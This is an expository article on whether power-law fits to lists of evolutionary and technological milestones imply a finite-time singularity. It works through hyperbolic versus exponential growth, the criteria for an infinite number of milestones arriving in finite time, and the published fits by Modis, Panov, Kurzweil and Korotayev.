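# Does a power-law fit to technological and evolutionary milestones imply a finite-time singularity?

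## What do the milestone charts plot, and what is a finite-time singularity?

Since about 2000, several authors have compiled lists of the major steps in the history of life and technology, from the origin of life (or of the Milky Way) to the internet, and noticed that the steps get closer together towards the present. About a billion years separate the first cells with a nucleus from the first multicellular life, and about three hundred years separate the printing press from the steam engine. On a chart with suitably scaled axes, these steps fall close to a straight line. If the line continues, it leads to a date at which new steps would come infinitely fast. Different versions of the chart have put that date at 2004, 2027 and 2029, and some writers call it the singularity. Whether that name is justified depends largely on what the axes measure.

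### The chart and its axes

The best-known chart of this kind is "Countdown to Singularity", from *The Singularity Is Near* by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005). Each point is a milestone, meaning an event that the compiler of the list counts as a major step in evolution or technology. The horizontal axis shows the milestone's age in years before the present, and the vertical axis shows the gap, meaning the number of years until the next milestone. Kurzweil's caption gives the examples of two billion years from the origin of life to cells and fourteen years from the personal computer to the World Wide Web. The notes on the book's website, *Countdown to Singularity*, cite ordinary scholarly sources for the dates, including studies of ancient carbon in Greenland rock and the Computer History Museum's timeline.

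The charts plot only dates and the gaps between them. A point's height is the difference between two neighbouring dates, so it comes from the same list of dates as its horizontal position. Kurzweil writes that order and complexity are the attributes growing in these charts, but neither axis measures them.

Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal ratios. For example, the distance from 10 years to 100 is the same as the distance from one billion to ten billion. On an ordinary time axis, recent milestones would be indistinguishable. If the axis covered four billion years in one metre, the invention of agriculture, some 11,000 years ago, would sit less than three thousandths of a millimetre from the present-day end. Kurzweil printed a version with an ordinary time axis and a logarithmic vertical axis, on which, as Kurzweil (2006) remarked, "it looks like everything just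 happened". The gaps between milestones also need a logarithmic axis because they too range from billions of years to about a decade.

A straight line of slope one on log-log paper means that every tenfold increase in a milestone's age goes with a tenfold increase in the gap before the next milestone, so the gap is always the same fraction of the age. Three entries from the list that the physicist Theodore Modis compiled, and that Korotayev (2018) reprints in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, roughly fit this pattern. Cells with a nucleus appeared 2 billion years ago and the next milestone came a billion years later, so the gap is half the age. The gap is three-quarters of the age for the first stone tools, 2.2 million years ago, and a little under three-fifths for the Renaissance, which Modis puts 539 years ago. The ages differ by a factor of nearly four million,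 but the fraction stays between one-half and three-quarters.

"Hardly" needs some care, though, because a logarithmic axis makes large differences look small. Over Modis's whole list, the fraction ranges from about a third to nine-tenths. This nearly threefold spread takes up less than half of one tenfold step on the chart, whose axis has nine of them.

### Five milestones before an endpoint

In a simple example, five milestones fall in years 0, 8, 12, 14 and 15, and the endpoint, t\*, is year 16. The time remaining, x = t\* − t, is the time from a milestone in year t to the endpoint. The event rate, y, is one divided by the gap that follows a milestone, in milestones per year. The event count, N, is the number of milestones so far.

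| Milestone | Year (t) | Time remaining (x) | Gap to the next | Event rate (y) | Event count (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 16 | 8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Second | 8 | 8 | 4 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Third | 12 | 4 | 2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Fourth | 14 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Fifth | 15 | 1 | unknown | unknown | 5 |

The fifth milestone has no gap to plot because the next milestone has not happened yet. So five milestones give four points on a chart, and Modis's 27 give 26.

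Each milestone has half as much time remaining as the one before it, so the shrink factor r is 2. In every row with a known rate, the rate equals 2 divided by the time remaining. This is the simplest case of a power law, y = C/x^β, with the constant C equal to 2 and the exponent β equal to 1. If the sequence continued this way, the next milestones would fall at years 15.5, 15.75 and 15.875, and infinitely many would fit before year 16, which makes year 16 an accumulation point.

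Kurzweil plotted the gaps between milestones, which shrink towards the present. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who compiled his own milestone list, plotted the rate at which milestones occur, which rises. Korotayev, a Moscow researcher on very long-run history, credits Panov with this step and adopts it. The two plots contain the same information, but a rising rate is easier to compare with the usual kinds of growth curve. It also makes the constant C easy to interpret. If C is 2, close to the value Korotayev fits to the real lists, milestones come about once a century when 200 years remain until the singularity, and about once a millennium when 2,000 remain.

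### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Suppose three quantities all start at 1 and reach 2 after eight years. The first grows linearly, gaining the same amount every year. The second grows exponentially, doubling every eight years. The third grows hyperbolically, following 16/(16 − t), which is the toy event rate multiplied by eight.

| Year | 0 | 8 | 12 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
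| Linear | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 2.88 | 3 | 4 |
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 2.83 | 3.36 | 3.67 | 4 | 8 |
| Hyperbolic | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | no value | no value |

The first two values, up to year 8, are the same for all three quantities. They differ in how long each later doubling takes. The linear quantity takes 8 years to double the first time, then 16, then 32. The exponential one takes 8 years every time. The hyperbolic one takes 8 years, then 4, then 2, then 1, and so on. These times add up to 16 years, so it doubles infinitely many times by year 16.

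Year 16 is a finite-time singularity, a finite date at which a modelled quantity, or its rate of change, becomes infinite. "Becomes infinite" means that it passes any given bound before that date. The hyperbolic quantity passes a million about eight minutes before the endpoint. The exponential quantity also passes a million, after about 160 years, but it is finite on every date. The exponential curve has no special date. The position of what Kurzweil calls its "knee", the stage at which growth becomes noticeable, depends on the scale of the graph.

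Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* discusses an equation that covers all three cases, X′ = gX^φ, where X is the size of whatever is growing, X′ is the speed at which it grows and g is a constant. The exponent φ sets how strongly size affects speed. With φ = 0, the speed never changes and growth is linear. With φ = 1, the speed is proportional to the size and growth is exponential. With any φ above 1, even slightly, X becomes infinite at a finite date. The hyperbola in the table has φ = 2, so doubling the size quadruples the speed. It grows by 1/16 a year when its size is 1, by 1/4 a year at 2, and by 1 a year at 4.

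Linear growth is a straight line on ordinary axes. Exponential growth is straight on a semi-logarithmic plot, where only the vertical axis is logarithmic, but the hyperbola still bends upwards there. The hyperbola is straight when both axes are logarithmic and the horizontal axis measures the time remaining. Its slope is −1 because the quantity doubles each time the time remaining halves. Exponential growth flattens out on these axes as the time remaining shrinks. For example, a quantity that doubles every 8 years doubles once between 16 and 8 years remaining, but completes only an eighth of a doubling between 2 years and 1.

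Placing a point on a log-log chart of this kind requires first choosing the endpoint from which time is measured. Kurzweil's chart measures time back from the present. In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), the blogger Kevin Drum complained that the chart stopped some thirty years before its publication. He extended the line to the previous month, found that world-changing inventions should be arriving about a week apart, and asked where they were. Kurzweil replied by email that extending a log-log plot is not valid, because a logarithmic time axis cannot extend into the future. He wrote that the plot was meant only to show that the acceleration had happened. Anyone who wanted to extend the trend should use an ordinary time axis, and an exponential trend on such an axis never reaches a mathematical singularity.

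Drum's absurd result follows from the axes. A line of slope one plotted against years before the present always ends at the present, whatever year that is, and it implies that a milestone one month old was followed by another within weeks. Korotayev avoids this by measuring back from a future date estimated from the fit. Moving the reference date from 2005 to 2029 makes no real difference for old milestones, because 24 years is negligible compared with the time since the Cambrian explosion. It matters a lot for recent ones, because an event in 1990 was 15 years before Drum's present but is 39 years before 2029.

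Kurzweil and Korotayev also read the same chart as two different curves. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, says the rate of major technological shifts doubles roughly every decade and that the acceleration is itself increasing. If the doubling time stayed at a decade, the gaps between milestones would halve every ten years. On a hyperbola, they halve whenever the time remaining before the singularity halves, so they shrink much faster near the end. An accelerating exponential of the kind Kurzweil describes comes closer to this pattern but is still finite on every date. Korotayev objects that the straight line on the logarithmic chart indicates a hyperbola, and that Kurzweil printed a graph of a hyperbola a few pages later, to explain the mathematical sense of "singularity", without noticing the resemblance.

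### Other things called the singularity

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil defines the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. He says growth rates will still be finite then, so his Singularity is not the endpoint of a fitted curve. He dates it to 2045, and according to Drum, he bases that date on the growth of computing power and on machines that design better machines.

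Sandberg counts nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature, which he thinks fall mostly into three groups. The first, which includes Kurzweil's, concerns accelerating change. The second concerns the intelligence explosion that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965, in which a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so each generation would build a cleverer one. The third concerns a prediction horizon, an idea Sandberg traces to the writer Vernor Vinge, beyond which change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to foresee. The first is a claim about speed, the second about a mechanism and the third about the limits of human knowledge, and a person could accept any of them without the others.

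None of them requires anything to become infinite. An intelligence explosion might follow an exponential, or level off after a few rounds. A formula can also have a finite-time singularity without involving clever machines, as with the hyperbolas people have fitted to world population. The sense that matches the mathematics is the last on Sandberg's list, "infinite progress", in which the rate of progress in some domain goes to infinity in finite time. Sandberg adds that few people, if any, find it plausible. Modis, who compiled the best-known set of milestones, appears on the list under another meaning, the inflexion point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow.

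Sandberg also notes that the word "singularity" misleads some critics into assuming that every technological singularity involves a mathematical one, so they dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

### From a line to a date

An author who wants to get from a milestone chart to a forecast has to take three steps.

The fit must be good, meaning that the points lie close to the curve and closer to it than to curves with no endpoint.

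The fit must also reflect a law, meaning that the gaps shrink in this way because of something in evolution and technology rather than because of how people choose and date milestones. Such a law would also hold for milestones that nobody has listed yet.

The law must also hold all the way to the endpoint. A relation can be real over billions of years and still fail in the last few decades, which are the ones the forecast is about. Sandberg compares finite-time singularities to those in theories of gravity, which mark where the theory stops applying.

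Authors differ in how much they infer from the fit. Korotayev infers a law, taking the closeness of the fit as evidence of "sufficiently rigorous global macroevolutionary regularities", but he expects the pace of change to slow down around the endpoint. He quotes the historian Akop Nazaretyan as someone who does infer a singularity, with the curve turning vertical around the middle of this century and the gaps between milestones vanishing.

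## What follows if the gaps shrink as a power of the time remaining?

Nazaretyan describes a curve that turns vertical as the gaps between milestones shrink to zero, which is true of some power laws but not others. In the relation y = C/x^β, the exponent β determines whether infinitely many milestones fall before the endpoint, and the constant C determines how much closer to the endpoint each milestone is than the one before. Both results follow from the formula alone, so they hold for any list of milestones that obeys it.

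### The number of milestones

Adding up the event rate over a stretch of years gives the number of milestones in that stretch. In the notation of calculus, dN/dt = C/x^β. Each passing year takes one year off the time remaining, so the sum can run over x instead, from the time remaining at the start, x0, down to the time remaining now. For β = 1, which is close to what the published fits give, the result is

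N = C · ln(x0/x)

where ln is the natural logarithm and N counts the milestones since the start. Korotayev derives the same formula in an appendix, where N stands for the planet's level of complexity and rises by one unit at each milestone.

As x shrinks to zero, x0/x and its logarithm grow without limit, so N is infinite at the endpoint. But logarithms grow very slowly. If the time remaining halves at every milestone, a sequence that starts 10 billion years before the endpoint needs 33 steps to get within about a year of it. Another 25 steps bring it within a second, and about 144 more bring it within the Planck time, roughly 5 × 10^−44 seconds, below which physicists have no accepted theory of time. After these roughly two hundred milestones, the infinitely many remaining ones all fall within the last Planck time.

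In practice, the number of milestones depends on the shortest gap one considers plausible. Stopping the sequence when a year remains gives 33 steps, and continuing until a day remains adds only about nine more.

Hyperbolas fitted to world population behave very differently near their endpoints, because the population itself, rather than its growth rate, follows C/(t\* − t). Each halving of the time remaining doubles such a population but adds only about one milestone to a count, so 33 halvings would multiply the population by 8.6 billion and add about 33 milestones. Korotayev sets out this difference, though he suspects a deep connection between the two curves. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, object that some earlier work wrongly treats the curves as products of the same process.

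### Exponents above and below 1

When β is not 1, adding up the rate gives a different formula:

N = C/(β − 1) · (1/x^(β−1) − 1/x0^(β−1))

The table compares three exponents. Each column starts with 16 years remaining and a rate of one milestone every eight years, so C is 1/2, 2 and 32 respectively. The middle column uses the event rate from the five-milestone example, 2/x.

| Time remaining (years) | N for β = 1/2 | N for β = 1 | N for β = 2 |
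|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.8 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 5.5 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 10.2 | 318 |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 14.8 | 3,198 |
| 0 | 4 | infinite | infinite |

With β = 2, a tenfold drop in the time remaining multiplies the number of milestones by about ten. For any β above 1, the multiple is about 10^(β−1). With β = 1, the same drop adds a fixed number of milestones, here 4.6.

With β = 1/2, the total never passes 4, even though the rate becomes infinite. The rate is 5 milestones a year when a hundredth of a year remains and 500 a year when a millionth remains, but the remaining time shrinks faster than the rate rises. So a rate can have a finite-time singularity while the number of events stays finite and even small.

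Real milestones come one at a time, so for exponents below 1 the sequence can step past the endpoint. Suppose each gap is one divided by the rate at its start. With β = 1/2 in the example above, each gap is 2√x years. The first gap is 8 years, which leaves 8. The second is 5.7 years, which leaves 2.3. The third is 3.1 years, longer than the time remaining, so the singularity would pass unnoticed between two milestones, and the next milestone would come about nine months after the endpoint, at a date for which the formula has no value.

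The outcome depends on the gap as a share of the time remaining, which is x^(β−1)/C. If β is below 1, this share grows as the endpoint approaches, until a single gap is longer than the time left. If β is above 1, the share shrinks, so milestones become ever denser relative to the time left. The share stays constant only if β = 1.

Whether β is slightly below or slightly above 1 determines whether the number of milestones is finite or infinite, but it has almost no practical effect. Take a sequence with β = 0.99 that starts 10 billion years before its endpoint with a first gap of 5 billion years. The sequence is finite because a gap eventually exceeds the time remaining. This first happens when less than a picosecond is left, so no one could observe the difference between a fitted exponent of 0.99 and one of 1.01.

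### Why a slope of −1 has no timescale

For β = 1, C is a pure number. A rate of 2/x milestones per year, with x in years, is also 2/x milestones per century, with x in centuries. For any other exponent, the units of C involve time, so C determines a particular length of time. In the β = 2 example, C is 32 years. The gap equals the time remaining when 32 years remain, so the law cannot hold any earlier. In the β = 1/2 example, this length is 4 years, and the law fails once less than 4 years remain.

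A list of a few dozen milestones that runs from billions of years to decades before the endpoint can follow a single power law only if β is very close to 1. If β were 2 on a list that began 10 billion years before the endpoint, C would have to be at least 10 billion years for the law to hold from the start. The list would then contain about 300 million milestones by the time 34 years remained.

Mathematicians call a pattern of points scale invariant if stretching or shrinking it leaves its statistical properties unchanged. Arratia (2016) derives the average density of such a pattern in *On the central role of scale invariant Poisson processes on (0, ∞)*. On a logarithmic axis, multiplying every distance by the same factor shifts the whole pattern sideways. If its statistical properties stay the same after every such shift, its average density must be constant along that axis. On an ordinary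 axis, this constant density θ becomes θ/x at distance x, which is the power law with exponent 1 and C = θ.

The formula for the number of points also has a random counterpart. Pitman and You (2021), in *The range of a self-similar additive gamma process …*, study a Poisson process, in which points fall independently of one another with a given average density. The average number of points between distances a and b is θ · ln(b/a). This depends only on the ratio of the distances, so every tenfold span holds the same number on average, whether it runs from 10 years to 100 or from one billion to ten billion. The exponent of 1 follows from the absence of any special timescale, regardless of what produces the points.

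Arratia adds that θ, unlike the density of an ordinary pattern, affects more than the pattern's scale. Points scattered evenly along an ordinary axis at two per year have a density of one when time is measured in six-month units, so they look exactly like points scattered at one per year. In a scale-invariant pattern, no change of units can turn a θ of 1 into a θ of 2, and some properties of the pattern change abruptly at particular values of θ. The same is true of C in a list of milestones.

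### What it means for C to be 2

With β = 1, the event rate at a milestone is C/x, so the gap that follows it is x/C. Subtracting the gap from the time remaining gives the time remaining at the next milestone:

x(next) = x − x/C = x · (1 − 1/C)

The shrink factor r is the time remaining at one milestone divided by the time remaining at the next, so r = C/(C − 1). If C is 2, each gap takes up half of the time remaining, and r is also 2. If C is 1, the first gap takes up all of the time remaining, so the next milestone falls on the endpoint. If C is below 1, the next milestone comes after the endpoint, even though β is 1.

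The time remaining at any milestone is the gap just completed divided by r − 1. If the time remaining halves at each milestone (r = 2), the endpoint is exactly as far ahead of the newest milestone as the previous milestone is behind it. In the five-milestone example, the fifth milestone came one year after the fourth and one year before the endpoint. If r were 3, the time remaining would be half the last gap, and if r were 1.5, it would be twice the last gap. Panov used r itself as the coefficient for the shortening of successive phases and estimated it at 2.67, which corresponds to a C of about 1.6.

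*2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, dates milestones by repeatedly halving the time left before an endpoint called Omega, measured in lifetimes of 80 years. Writing and the first civilisations come 2^6 lifetimes (5,120 years) before Omega, the Chinese invention of book printing 2^4 lifetimes (1,280 years) before it, and the dismantling of weapons after the Cold War half a lifetime before it. Schmidhuber allows each date an error of about ten per cent. The series reaches back more than 40,000 years, which Schmidhuber equates with 2^9 lifetimes in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*. Going from 2^9 lifetimes to half a lifetime takes only ten halvings.

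Schmidhuber describes these intervals as "exponentially declining", Korotayev insists that such a series is hyperbolic, and Nazaretyan, as Korotayev quotes him, speaks of a "logarithmic law". All three descriptions can be true of the same sequence. The gaps shrink exponentially with the number of milestones, since each gap is shorter than the last by the same factor. The event rate grows hyperbolically with the calendar date, and the number of milestones grows with the logarithm of x0/x. Confusion arises when someone takes Schmidhuber's description to mean that the gaps shrink exponentially with time.

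### Why the logarithmic formula counts too many

The halving rule and the logarithmic formula disagree about how many milestones there are. For C = 2, halving the time remaining takes one milestone under the rule, but the formula gives 2 · ln 2, or 1.39. The longer each gap is compared with the time remaining, the larger the disagreement:

| C | Gap as a share of time remaining | Shrink factor r | Formula's count for each actual milestone |
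|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2/3 | 3 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1.5 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 1/100 | 1.01 | 1.005 |

The formula overcounts milestones because it lets the rate rise during a gap. In the five-milestone example, the rate, 2/x, is 1/8 per year when 16 years remain, which produces a gap of 8 years. Over those 8 years the rate doubles to 1/4, so adding it up gives more than the one milestone that actually happens. When gaps are short, the rate hardly changes before the next milestone and the error is small.

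The error is large on a real list. Modis's 27 milestones run from 10 billion years before 2029 to about 34 years before it. With C = 2, the logarithmic formula gives 39 milestones after the first, whereas halving the remaining time at each step gives 28, and Modis lists 26. Bellina and colleagues warn about the same problem, noting that the two best-known lists have only 27 and 20 points over ten billion years.

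Bellina and colleagues' remedy is to go from milestone to milestone, each time raising the rate by its current slope multiplied by the gap. This extrapolates the rate in a straight line, while the hyperbola bends upwards, so for C = 2 the gaps shrink by a factor of 1.5 instead of 2. The sequence then runs past the fitted endpoint, which Bellina and colleagues take as a sign that step-by-step models have no singularity. However, gaps that shrink by a factor of 1.5 each time still have a finite sum. In the five-milestone example, they would shrink to zero in year 24 instead of year 16.

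The logarithmic formula is exactly right on average if milestones arrive at random and the chance of one keeps rising during the wait, because the expected number is then the integral of the rate, as LTCC's *Stochastic Processes* (2016) explains. This is true of the scale-invariant process that Pitman and You study, in which each milestone multiplies the time remaining by a random fraction drawn afresh from the same distribution. For θ = 2 the average fraction is two-thirds, so a gap uses up a third of the time remaining on average, not half. A value of C near 2 therefore means that each gap halves the time remaining only if C comes from rates calculated as one divided by the gap after each milestone, which is how Korotayev calculates them.

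### When the gaps add up to a finite time

Other patterns besides a power law can also lead to an endpoint. A sequence of infinitely many milestones has an endpoint if and only if the gaps between them add up to a finite time. They do whenever each gap is shorter than the last by a fixed factor above 1, even a factor of 1.01.

Gaps that shrink towards zero do not guarantee a finite-time singularity. Gaps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on become as short as one likes, but their sum grows without limit, because the third and fourth add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four, the eight after that, and so on. Milestones spaced like this would keep coming faster forever, with no date at which they became infinitely frequent.

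Growth curves can behave in the same way. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, considers what happens if an artificial intelligence of level A works on improving itself. If it improves at a rate proportional to A², A grows hyperbolically. If the rate is proportional to A · ln(A), A grows as a double exponential, which is e raised to a power that itself grows exponentially. The doubling times then shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and Kendiukhov concludes that the system never reaches a singularity. Plotted over a few decades, such a curve could look as explosive as a hyperbola.

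The criterion also works for random milestones. In probability theory, a birth process is a count that rises by one after each random wait, where the average wait depends on the current count. An explosion occurs when infinitely many events happen in a finite time. Kumar, in *Applied Probability*, gives the example of a process in which each jump halves the time left until the one-second mark, so it makes infinitely many jumps in the first second.

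Suppose the waits are independent and each has an exponential distribution, which describes the wait for an event that is equally likely at every moment. In *Continuous Markov chains*, a set of lecture slides from Purdue University, Samy T. proves that infinitely many events then occur in a finite time with probability 1 if the average waits have a finite sum, and with probability 0 if they do not.

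If the average waits have a finite sum, the total wait T has a finite average, so T is finite with probability 1. The other half of the proof uses the average value of e^(−T). Because the waits are independent, this average is a product with one factor, 1/(1 + m), for each wait, where m is the average length of that wait. If the averages have an infinite sum, the product is zero. Since e^(−T) is never negative, its average can be zero only if T is infinite with probability 1.

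For instance, if the average wait is one divided by the current count, the process never explodes, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite. If the average wait is one divided by the square of the count, the process is certain to explode, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite, at about 1.64.

The theorem implies that an explosion is certain when the average waits are 8, 4, 2 and 1 years and so on, but it does not fix the date. The explosion comes after 16 years on average, with a standard deviation of a little over 9 years. As milestones pass, the uncertainty shrinks in years but not as a fraction of the average time left. When that average is 2 years, the standard deviation is still more than half of it. So the endpoint of such a random list is not a fixed date, even if the law behind the list is known exactly. In the scale-invariant process, by contrast, the rate depends on the calendar date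 and the endpoint is fixed from the beginning.

### The same 27 milestones with and without an endpoint

A finite list of milestones always covers a finite time, so it meets the criterion trivially and can't show whether infinitely many gaps would have a finite sum. Whether there is an endpoint depends entirely on milestones that have not yet happened.

In a list of 27 milestones where each gap is half the one before and the last gap is 40 years, the first gap is about 1.3 billion years. If the halving continues, the next gaps are 20, 10, 5, 2.5 years and so on. These gaps add up to 40 years, so infinitely many milestones would occur within 40 years of the 27th.

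In another future, the next gaps are 26.7, 20, 16 and 13.3 years, which are 80 years divided by 3, 4, 5, 6 and so on. The gaps keep shrinking towards zero, but their sum is infinite. This second future has had one new milestone by the date of the first future's endpoint, and six after a century. In the long run, the number of milestones grows exponentially, doubling about every 55 years, but it remains finite at every date.

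Someone who compiled the list at the 27th milestone would have the same dates in either case. The points would lie exactly on the same line, with a slope of −1, and the best-fitting hyperbola would have its endpoint 40 years ahead. One more milestone would distinguish these two futures, but another pair could agree for 28 milestones, or for a thousand, before diverging.

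## What did the published fits find?

Most of the published endpoints come from two lists of milestones. Modis compiled one in Geneva and Panov the other in Moscow, within about a year of each other. Both fitted curves to their own lists, and in 2018 Korotayev fitted a power law to each list.

### Modis's thirteen sources

Modis began with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. Critics said that the choice could be biased, so he looked for lists that other people had drawn up. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis merged thirteen lists containing 302 dates. The lists include Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which fits the history of the universe into one year, lists from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, and one that the biochemist and Nobel laureate Paul Boyer supplied on request. Modis added his own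 list as the thirteenth, partly because only Sagan's among the others covered the twentieth century, and it is too coarse to separate recent events. As a result, each milestone of the last hundred years is based on a single entry.

To merge the lists, Modis sorted the dates into time bins that get wider towards the past. He chose the widths so that each bin contained one cluster of dates, and he used the peak of each cluster as the date of one "canonical" milestone. Bins like these favour milestones that are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, which matters for whether the pattern is an artefact. This gave 28 milestones. Kurzweil charted them in 2005 without the Big Bang, and the remaining 27 form the Modis–Kurzweil series.

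Each date summarises a cluster of events, so it can be far from the actual date of the event that the cluster is named after. For instance, the series dates the asteroid collision that killed the dinosaurs to 54.6 million years ago, while Panov dates it to 66 million years ago. The labels also differ between sources. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, dates agriculture to 19,200 years ago and techniques for starting fire to 11,000 years ago. Korotayev swaps these labels and treats the older date for agriculture as a misprint. The swap doesn't change the fits, because they use only the dates.

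Modis wanted to measure complexity rather than find an endpoint. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all milestones are equally important, the complexity each one adds is inversely proportional to the gap that follows, so what Modis calls the change in complexity is the event rate in different units.

He plotted this quantity against the milestone's number in the list and fitted two curves. In the exponential fit, the rate grows by a factor of 2.13 at every milestone. The other curve is bell-shaped, the slope of a logistic S-curve, and peaks around 1990. Modis prefers the bell curve, giving it a confidence level of 70 per cent and the exponential 30 per cent. The two curves differ mostly at the last gap, the 45 years from the cluster around 1950 to the internet. With the published parameters, the exponential gives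 29 years for that gap and the bell curve gives 42. Modis later wrote that the two curves fit the data about equally well apart from the most recent point.

The gaps between milestones in the exponential fit shrink by a constant factor, so their sum is finite and the fit has an endpoint. The list dates the internet to 1995, and the fit's next gaps are 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years. All the gaps after 1995 add up to about 25 years, which puts the endpoint around 2020.

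### Panov's biospheric revolutions

Panov presented his list at a Moscow seminar in November 2003 and published it in 2004 and 2005. In the English version, *Scaling law of the biological evolution* (2005), he says that no exact method exists for selecting "biospheric revolutions" and offers the list as a hypothesis. He took the older entries from palaeontology and the human ones from the Russian scholars Igor Diakonov and Sergei Kapitza, who had each divided history into periods. He adds that any date could change by up to 30 per cent of its age without harming the analysis.

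The table gives both lists for the last 40,000 years. Where Panov gives a range of dates, it uses the midpoint, as Korotayev does.

| Modis–Kurzweil series | Years before 2000 | Panov series | Years before 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock art | 35,800 | Upper Palaeolithic revolution | 40,000 |
| Techniques for starting fire | 19,200 | – | – |
| Agriculture | 11,000 | Neolithic revolution | 10,500 |
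| Wheel, writing | 4,907 | Urban revolution, writing | 5,500 |
| Democracy, city states, Buddha | 2,437 | Empires, Socrates, Buddha | 2,650 |
| Zero and decimals, fall of Rome | 1,440 | Beginning of the Middle Ages | 1,485 |
| Renaissance, printing press | 539 | First industrial revolution, printing | 500 |
| Steam engine, political revolutions | 225 | Steam and electricity | 165 |
| Modern physics, cars, aeroplanes | 100 | – | – |
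| DNA structure, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | Information revolution | 50 |
| Internet, human genome | 5 | End of the communist bloc, global information networks | 9 |

Panov's oldest milestones are the origin of life 4 billion years ago, the rise of atmospheric oxygen 1.5 billion years ago and the Cambrian explosion. Modis lists milestones at 10, 4, 2 and 1 billion years ago and dates the Cambrian explosion to 430 million years ago.

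Panov assumed that each phase of evolution is shorter than the last by a constant factor α, which is the shrink factor r. This gives

t(n) = t\* − T/α^n

where t(n) is the date of milestone number n and T is the length of the whole period. The logarithm of the time remaining then falls by the same amount at each milestone, so a plot of that logarithm against n is a straight line. Panov found the best line at α = 2.67 ± 0.15 and t\* = 2004 ± 15 years. The first few phases show how the rule works. The gap from the origin of life to the rise of oxygen is 2.5 billion years. Dividing it by 2.67 gives 940 million years, and the next gap in the English list is 930 million. Dividing again gives 350 million, against 335 million in the list. The third division gives 131 million, and there the list has 169 million.

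Panov calls the formula a description, not a theory, and warns against using it for serious prediction far into the future or past. He does extrapolate it one step back, because his paper is about the origin of life. If the chemistry that led to life was an earlier phase that followed the same formula, it should have taken between 5 and 7 billion years, but on Earth it had less than 200 million. To explain the mismatch, Panov proposes that the chemistry took place on older planets, from which life travelled to Earth. The mismatch could also be a sign that the formula does not extend beyond the listed milestones.

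### Korotayev's power law

Modis and Panov fitted their curves against each milestone's number in the sequence. Korotayev fitted the event rate against the time remaining until the singularity, so his calculation does not use that number.

For the Modis–Kurzweil series, he used Kurzweil's chart "Canonical Milestones". He found another of Kurzweil's charts slightly more convincing but could not trace its data. He turned each gap into an event rate, as Panov had done, and then chose the endpoint by least squares. This amounts to fitting a straight line to the logarithms of rate and time remaining for each candidate date, and keeping the date with the smallest sum of squared deviations. The slope of the best line gives β, and its height gives C.

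| | Modis–Kurzweil series | Panov series |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted curve | y = 2.054/x^1.003 | y = 1.886/x^1.01 |
| Endpoint | 2029 | 2027 |
| R² | 0.9989 | 0.9991 |

R² is the share of the variation in the data that the fitted curve accounts for, so a value of 1 would put every point exactly on the curve. Because the regression uses logarithms, it is the variation in the logarithm of the rate that counts here. Turning the first formula back into gaps shows how close the individual points are:

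| Milestone | Years before 2029 | Gap in the list (years) | Gap from the formula (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mammals, birds and dinosaurs | 210 million | 71 million | 108 million |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.65 million | 1.12 million |
| Agriculture | 11,029 | 6,093 | 5,520 |
| Steam engine | 254 | 125 | 126 |
| Modern physics | 129 | 50 | 64 |
| DNA structure, transistor | 79 | 45 | 39 |

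The formula is nearly exact for the steam engine and about 50 per cent too high for the first mammals. Across all 26 gaps, the typical deviation is about 20 per cent. An R² of 0.9989 is compatible with errors this large because the rate varies by a factor of more than 100 million, from one milestone in six billion years to one in 45 years. The formula therefore gives the right order of magnitude for every gap, but it is less accurate than the R² suggests.

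For the Panov series, the new endpoint is 23 years later than Panov's own, more than the 15 years he allowed for error. Korotayev's talk slides, *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, also give an endpoint of 2064 when Panov's formula is applied to human history alone.

Korotayev mainly criticizes Kurzweil for calling this acceleration exponential. Korotayev (2025), a reprint of the report with legible charts in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, shows an exponential fitted to the same 26 points, with an R² of 0.28. An exponential has a single doubling time, which can't fit gaps that shrink from billions of years to decades. In Korotayev's best exponential fit, the milestone rate rises by a factor of e (2.72) roughly every billion years and reaches about one milestone every 140,000 years by 2029.

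That is strong evidence against a fixed doubling time, but not against the accelerating exponential that Kurzweil describes in his text. It also doesn't count against Modis's fit, which is exponential in the milestone's number in the sequence rather than in calendar time.

### Shrink factors from the dates

The shrink factor r should equal C/(C − 1), which is 1.95 for the Modis–Kurzweil series and 2.13 for the Panov series. The factors calculated from the dates are larger. In the Modis–Kurzweil series, the time remaining before 2029 falls from 10 billion years at the first milestone to 34 years at the last. That takes 26 steps, an average factor of 2.12 per step. In the Panov series, the time remaining before 2027 falls from 4 billion years to 36 years in 19 steps, an average factor of 2.65, which is close to Panov's own estimate of 2.67.

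Part of the difference comes from the exponent, which is 1.01 rather than exactly 1. When four billion years remain, x^0.01 is 1.25, so the fitted rate is a fifth lower than 1.886/x and the gaps are longer. On average, a gap in the Panov series takes up 60 per cent of the time remaining, compared with the 53 per cent calculated from C alone.

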